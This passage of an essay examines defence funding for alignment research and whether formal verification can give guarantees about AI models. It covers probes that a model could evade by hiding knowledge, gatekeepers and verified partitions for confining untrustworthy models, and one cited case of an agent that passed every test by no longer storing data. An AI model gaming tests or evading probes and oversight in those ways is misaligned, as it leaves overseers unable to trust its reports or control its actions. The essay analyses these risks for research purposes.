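Supporters see AI Forge as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems, where mistakes can kill people. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the White House science office and the NSF to make AI assurance and security research priorities in the Action Plan, and expected other federal agencies to help shape the plans. University researchers also need what the programme offers. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, said in the NSF's announcement that some research needs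 both massive scale and the kind of deep work universities do, and is hard to pursue in a company or a university alone.

The military already uses AI and would not stop if alignment researchers refused its grants. If they stay away, people who know less about deception and misgeneralisation may do the testing instead. Because of the open licences, a method that a university develops for a military agent could also protect hospital patients. The programme's government sponsors include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and US Cyber Command, all of which might use the results. SCOMP's developers would have welcomed such sponsors, although the sponsors have not promised to buy anything.

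Critics worry that the money will narrow the field. Much as Forman described in physics, graduate students could come to think of alignment as adherence to operator intent because the sponsor's list of challenges uses that phrase. The Anthropic dispute might add to the pressure by making researchers hesitate to ask the Pentagon to fund work on when a model should refuse a military order, even though AI Forge's published terms do not forbid the topic.

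At its present size, AI Forge probably can't redirect the whole field. The UK's fund and private foundations offer researchers alternatives, which American computer security researchers mostly lacked in the 1970s. The risk would grow if other funders withdrew or if AI Forge became much larger. It is also greater for a university group that gets most of its income from the programme.

The other worry is faster military adoption, the danger described in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. DARPA makes no secret of its interest in adoption, and tells AI companies that the programme will help prepare their systems for high-stakes missions. Better assurance can make each use of AI safer and still increase the total number of accidents. With invented numbers:

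```
before:   100 deployments × 2% chance of a serious failure  =  2 expected failures
after:    300 deployments × 1% chance of a serious failure  =  3 expected failures
```

Research that halves a system's failure rate does not necessarily make the world safer if it also leads to more deployments. The extra deployments might still be worth it if they saved lives in other ways, for example by replacing a less reliable system.

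Supporters cannot fully rely on both of their main arguments at once. If the military would deploy AI just as quickly without the research, the research can only make those deployments safer, and AI Forge cannot keep its promise to speed up adoption. If distrust is holding adoption back, AI Forge may keep that promise, but supporters then have to defend the additional deployments as well as the research.

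Whether deployment waits for alignment research probably depends on the use. An agency can adopt an AI system for paperwork without waiting for interpretability research, but a certification official might refuse to approve an autonomous weapon until someone can explain its decisions. The case for accepting defence funding is therefore strongest for research on systems already in use and for tests that could lead an agency to reject a system. It is weaker for research whose main effect would be to remove the last objection to a weapon the military would otherwise not deploy.

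## Whether proof methods carry over from kernels to AI models

AI Forge's sponsors want verifiable evidence that a model adheres to operator intent. The best evidence about seL4 was a machine-checked proof, and an opinion article in Defense One (2025) extends this approach to AI, citing the HACMS quadcopter and claiming that a system with a proof will behave as intended even in conditions nobody has imagined. That claim is too strong even for the quadcopter, whose proofs assumed working hardware. But premise 4 of the argument from precedent depends partly on whether it is reasonable to hope for such proofs about AI models. If proof suits kernels but not AI models, the history of verification is a weaker guide to what defence money can do for alignment.

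### What made a kernel provable

The seL4 proof relied on conditions that a large language model mostly lacks:

| What the proof needed | seL4 | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | About 4,900 lines on what the kernel may do | None for honesty or good judgement |
| A small program designed for proof | About 10,000 lines of C, written with the proof in mind | Billions of numbers or more, set by training |
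| Stated assumptions | Correct hardware, start-up code and cache management | Few that would hold, since users and websites can send it almost anything |

The theorem about seL4 is a refinement theorem. If B(P) is the set of behaviours that a program P can produce, and B(S) is the set that its specification S allows, then P refines S when B(P) ⊆ B(S). Provers establish this one step at a time, much as Bell and LaPadula did for their secure states. Take a program that hands out waiting jobs. Its specification keeps a set of jobs and may remove any one of them. The program keeps a list and always removes the first. Say that a list matches a set if the two have the same members. The prover then has to show two things:

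```
start:   the program's first list matches the specification's first set
step:    if list L matches set S, and the program turns L into L′,
         the specification can turn S into some S′ that matches L′
```

By induction, every run of the program then matches a run that the specification allows. If the list is [a, b, c], the program removes a and leaves [b, c]. The specification also allows removing a, which leaves {b, c}, so the two steps match.

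The match between program and specification fails for the list [a, b, a]. The program removes the first a and leaves [b, a], which still corresponds to the set {a, b}, but the specification requires an element to be removed from that set. The prover must therefore also prove the invariant that no job is ever in the list twice.

A neural network is also a program, so someone could prove a refinement theorem about it. The specification would be the network's arithmetic, which consists of steps like multiplying the inputs by specific weights and adding the results. A proof that the software on the chip performs exactly this arithmetic would be useful because it would rule out bugs and sabotage in that software. But the specification would contain the weights, so it would allow anything the model had learned to do, and the same proof would work for an honest model or a deceptive one.

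### A property that does have a formula

Some useful statements about networks do not depend on the weights in this way. Robustness, one of AI Forge's original topics, is the best studied. A classifier f is robust at an input x, up to a tolerance ε, if small changes to the input never change its answer:

```
for every x′:   if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each i,   then f(x′) = f(x)
```

Consider a tiny network that takes two sensor readings about a ship and classifies the ship as civilian if the score is above 0:

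```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
score = h₁ − h₂
```

For readings of 10 and 8, h₁ is 18, h₂ is 2 and the score is 16, so the ship counts as civilian. Now suppose an enemy can shift each reading by up to 2. There are infinitely many possible pairs of readings, but a prover can follow the whole range through the network at once:

```
x₁ in [8, 12]            x₂ in [6, 10]
x₁ + x₂ in [14, 22]      so h₁ in [14, 22]
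x₁ − x₂ in [−2, 6]       so h₂ in [0, 6]
score in [14 − 6, 22 − 0] = [8, 22]
```

The score stays above 0, which proves that no such enemy can change the answer.

If the enemy can shift each reading by up to 5, the same method gives h₁ in [8, 28], h₂ in [0, 12] and a score in [−4, 28]. That settles nothing. The network is in fact still robust, because the lowest score it can produce on these readings is 6. The method is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ to be 5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ to be 15. Splitting the range of x₁ in the middle fixes this:

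```
x₁ in [5, 10]:     h₁ ≥ 8     h₂ ≤ 7      score ≥ 1
x₁ in [10, 15]:    h₁ ≥ 13    h₂ ≤ 12     score ≥ 1
```

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of every input gives four boxes for two inputs, about a million for 20, and roughly 10²³⁶ for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. More than a dozen verification tools use tighter bounds and split only where it helps. But exact verification is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so no known method is fast in every case.

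Robustness is also a weak property. A network that labels every ship civilian is perfectly robust, even though it can never identify a military one. And someone attacking a language model rewrites the request as a story or in another language, rather than making the small changes to the input that robustness covers. The natural requirement would be that two requests with the same meaning get the same answer, but nobody has a formula for "the same meaning".

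### Why honesty has no formula yet

For an ordinary program, one kind of honesty is easy to specify. Suppose a convoy planner calculates an arrival time and then reports one to the commander:

```
for every run:   reported_arrival = estimated_arrival
```

A prover can check this because a programmer decided that the variable "estimated_arrival" would hold the estimate. Nobody makes that decision for a language model. Its estimate, if it has a single one, is somewhere in the millions of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A general definition would have to look more like this:

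```
for every input x and claim p:
    if the model asserts p on x, then the model believes p on x
```

"Asserts" and "believes" both need definitions. The definition of "asserts" has to specify how to turn any text, including hints and half-truths, into a list of claims. The definition of "believes" has to do the same for the model's internal numbers, which is even harder.

Replacing "the model believes p" with "p is true" in the formula would classify every honest mistake as a lie and miss any lie that happened to be true. It would also require a formal account of all the facts a model might talk about.

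Another substitute is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. With a fixed probe, the formula has an exact meaning and a prover could start work. But the theorem would be about the probe, so a model could satisfy it and still mislead people if it encoded some of its knowledge in a form the probe did not detect. System Z similarly satisfied Bell and LaPadula's conditions without being secure.

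Intent is probably even harder to specify. The operator who ordered photographs of a bridge never thought about hospital roofs, so a specification written in advance would not have covered them. A prover cannot check a model's behaviour against a preference the operator has not yet formed.

None of this proves that such formulas are impossible. People had no mathematical definition of secrecy in 1970 either. But Bell and LaPadula had the military's written rules to start from, whereas nobody has equally exact rules for what counts as a belief.

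### Proofs from interpretability

Even when a specification is trivial to write, the network can be too big to check against it. Interpretability might help directly with this problem, because an explanation of how a network works can shorten a proof about it.

Suppose a network has to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The brute-force proof runs it on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million. Now suppose researchers discover that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. In simplified form, a shorter proof could check each part separately:

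```
for each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers:   the larger gets more attention
for each of the 64 numbers:                         copying it gives the right output
```

That is 2,080 checks. They are enough only if the margins outweigh everything the network does that the explanation leaves out.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried proof methods on very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They trained the networks to find the largest number in a list, and wrote programs that used an explanation of a network to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. More understanding gave shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave higher guarantees. The second finding may matter more for alignment, because a fluent but wrong explanation, one of DARPA's worries, should yield a poor guarantee.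 *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly for this reason, as a test that works on mechanistic explanations from any source.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation always leaves some small effects unexplained, and a proof has to assume the worst about all of them together. With invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 leftover effects, each of which can move the score by up to 0.01 in either direction:

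```
worst case, all in the same direction:    1,000 × 0.01   =  10
typical case, random directions:          √1,000 × 0.01  ≈  0.3
```

If the right answer leads by 1, the network will almost always be right, but the proof fails. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for typical-case guarantees. That seems sensible for accidents but is less reassuring against an attacker, who will look for the rare input on which the errors line up.

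The networks in the original paper had a single layer and lacked components that language models normally have, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Wu and colleagues took up the method in 2024, as did Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. By October 2026, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had both worked on the original paper, were among the authors of a project that used AI to verify ordinary software. This suggests that proofs are currently easier to get for ordinary software than for AI models, though it doesn't mean the earlier idea was wrong.

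### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way round the missing definition of honesty, which is to specify what happens in the world and leave the model's beliefs out of it. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's surroundings respond to what it does;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen in that world;
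- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

For a helicopter with a no-fly zone, the world model could describe how the aircraft moves in any wind up to 30 metres a second. The specification would forbid entering the zone, and the verifier would have to show that no permitted wind could push the helicopter in. If real gusts never exceed 20 metres a second, the extra 10 are a safety margin. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err towards covering too many conditions where possible.

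Proof checking is attractive mainly because it lets the AI model remain a black box. An untrusted model proposes an action with a proof that the action is safe, and a small trusted program checks the proof before the action is taken, so the model's honesty matters much less.

The obvious objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is right. A guarantee about the real world has two parts:

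```
chance of harm  ≤  chance of harm if the world model is adequate
                   +  chance that the world model is inadequate

                ≤  0.000001 + 0.01  ≈  1 in 100
```

If a verifier has proved a bound of one in a million on the probability of failure, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, making the bound a thousand times tighter would hardly change the total risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in an assurance case, accordingly stresses that the verified model has to correspond to the real system.

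*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. A commenter gave an example from computing, where the rules are exact. A program that can send requests over the internet might send a series of innocent-looking ones that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Proving that it never will would require the code of every system it might contact. The commenter thought that proving a piece of synthetic DNA harmless would be much harder.

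Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued alongside the physicist Max Tegmark for provably safe AI, replied in the comments. He pointed out that physicists do have a complete theory of the forces at work in everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. He also said that people do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He mainly wanted to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer chips against attacks by AI. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could act outside any protected infrastructure, so protecting it would be a partial solution at best.

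Omohundro's argument from physics is weak because a verifier needs a model at the level of helicopters and databases. Engineers build those models largely from experiments, and nobody has derived the models' errors from first principles. His argument from design is much better because it describes how seL4 succeeded, but it also limits the proposal to places where engineers already have good models.

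Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the context. This answers most of the objection for a helicopter flying near a fence, where a safety margin can allow for wind. But a general assistant talks to millions of people, so its context includes how they will react, and no similar margin will cover that.

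### Safeguarded AI and CLARA

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a civilian funder modelled on DARPA, began a programme led by Dalrymple called Safeguarded AI in mid-2024. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks everything the AI proposes to do.

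The programme had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI models for the work, but ARIA has since cancelled that strand and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved so fast that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out the current plan, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and should end in late 2027.

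Much of the programme therefore now uses AI to verify software, although the original plan was to put verification around AI. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for links between critical systems such as power grids. HACMS did similar work, and both Dalrymple and Ammann cite it as evidence that verified software can withstand serious attacks.

Ammann still hopes the programme can verify neural networks that control physical equipment, using certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a network controls the frequency of a power grid. If a checker can confirm that each step reduces the deviation from the target frequency to at most 0.8 times its previous value, then after ten steps at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original deviation remains. In a real grid, the quantity that shrinks would be far more complicated, and another neural network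 might have to find it. But the property being verified would still be about frequencies, which engineers can measure and write down.

Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS in its early years, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. She had returned to DARPA in 2021 and led its Information Innovation Office, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher*. Her predecessor at ARIA, Ilan Gur, approved the change of direction before she arrived. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) expected her appointment to raise questions about a shift towards defence research. The appointment is also a small piece of evidence for the precedent, because it gives a civilian funder of AI assurance access to experience gained on a defence programme.

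DARPA's own effort, CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), would change what developers build by adding automated reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit rules, to machine learning. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", which has to rest on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks. The military reason for CLARA is the same as for AI Forge. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that the difficulty of verifying machine learning is slowing its adoption in critical uses.

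Designing a system so that it can be proved correct worked for seL4, which is a good precedent for CLARA's approach. But some systems include learned parts. If a neural network identifies vehicles and a set of rules decides what to attack, a prover can show that the rules never select a vehicle labeled "ambulance". If the network labels an ambulance as a truck, the rules could select it and the theorem would still hold. CLARA aims to extend logic further into the learned parts than this, which is why it is basic research. Asked what happens if a system has to learn the structure of its own probability model, DARPA replied that it expected this to be one of the technical challenges.

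It is too early to judge CLARA's results. DARPA (2026) extended the deadline for proposals to 17 April and the planned start to 22 June 2026, so even if the programme starts on time, it will be only about six months old in December. The leading AI companies continue to build large neural networks, and even if CLARA succeeds completely, its systems might not do enough of what those networks do to replace them.

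### Proofs by the million lines

The biggest change since HACMS is that AI agents can now write the proofs. Georges Gonthier's landmark 2005 machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem had about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, in 11 days. Their proof has about 13 million lines, by Anthropic's count. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a 43.1-million-line proof of the classification of finite simple groups that took 24 days. The agents worked from about 15,000 pages of published proof and found 34 noteworthy places where they had to depart from it.

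The change is smaller than line counts suggest, because AI agents write long-winded proofs. But both theorems were far beyond what human teams could formalise in weeks.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's proof himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. That should matter less to a security engineer protecting a kernel, who mainly needs a theorem to be true, than to mathematicians, who want to understand why it is true.

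AI agents have also started on real software, and the results would have astonished the Orange Book's authors:

| Project | What the proof covers | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | Security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries | October 2026 |
| Zellic and V12 | A complete Linux program on an x86 processor | October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Security of one-to-one messaging in Signal's code | November 2026 |

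The libraries were real ones from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with random inputs. Their proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work on the libraries also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes combining frontier models with expert guidance for the x86 program. All three projects verified machine code, which Nibaldi had called for only at the top level.

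When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the tool could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to supervise it closely as a "project manager". Galois knew from its work on HACMS what such proofs normally involve.

People can accept a proof from an AI they do not trust because Lean, like LCF, has a small core that checks every step. The core cannot check whether the theorem states what they want proved.

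Google DeepMind's project shows how much that leaves for people to do. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, divided the work between an agent that wrote specifications with human guidance and a team of agents that wrote proofs without it. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves:

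```
6,500,000 lines of proof ÷ 26,000 trusted lines  =  250 lines of proof per trusted line

26,000 trusted lines ÷ 100 lines an hour         =  260 hours of careful reading
```

The 260-hour estimate depends on a guessed reading speed, but it is far less than the 11 person-years spent on seL4's proof. It is still more time than most customers will spend, and an error in those lines could invalidate the guarantee. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs also cover only a small test program built around Signal's code for one-to-one messages, not the whole library.

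Companies that do this work agree that specification is now the main difficulty. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Both companies sell or use verification, but neither has an obvious reason to invent this problem.

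An incomplete specification is also more dangerous with a capable AI than with a human programmer. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet passed every test. A proof would not have caught the problem either if the specification had also failed to mention storage. Few human programmers would have stopped storing the data just because the specification didn't mention it.

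Cheaper proofs allow longer specifications. If effort grows with the square of a specification's length, as Matichuk and colleagues found for human-written proofs, then making each line of proof 100 times cheaper allows a specification ten times as long on the same budget. AI can also help people write specifications by looking for odd cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann's programme is funding work on this, though she notes that how much it helps will depend on how well aligned the AI agents are. A misaligned agent could mislead people far more easily through the specification than through the proof.

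For language models, however, defining terms such as "believes" has always been a bigger problem than the length of the specification. The ability to produce a billion lines of proof would not help a team that cannot define those terms. It would also not make brute force practical on a network with more possible inputs than any computer could go through. Making proofs easier to produce might help most with the compact proofs that Gross and colleagues tried, since AI agents could test thousands of explanations of a network and keep those that gave good guarantees. Somebody would still have to find a way to deal with whatever those explanations did not cover.

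The proof methods used for kernels carry over most directly to the computers around a model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends formal methods for critical components of data centres that run AI, along with minimal features, fixed software and limited connections. This is the same approach as the security kernel, and it raises few new problems of specification. A verified partition could confine an untrustworthy model much as the camera partition confined the HACMS red team. But the camera's partition only had to stop commands from getting out, while a language model's partition has to let out the answers people run the model to get, including any dishonest ones.
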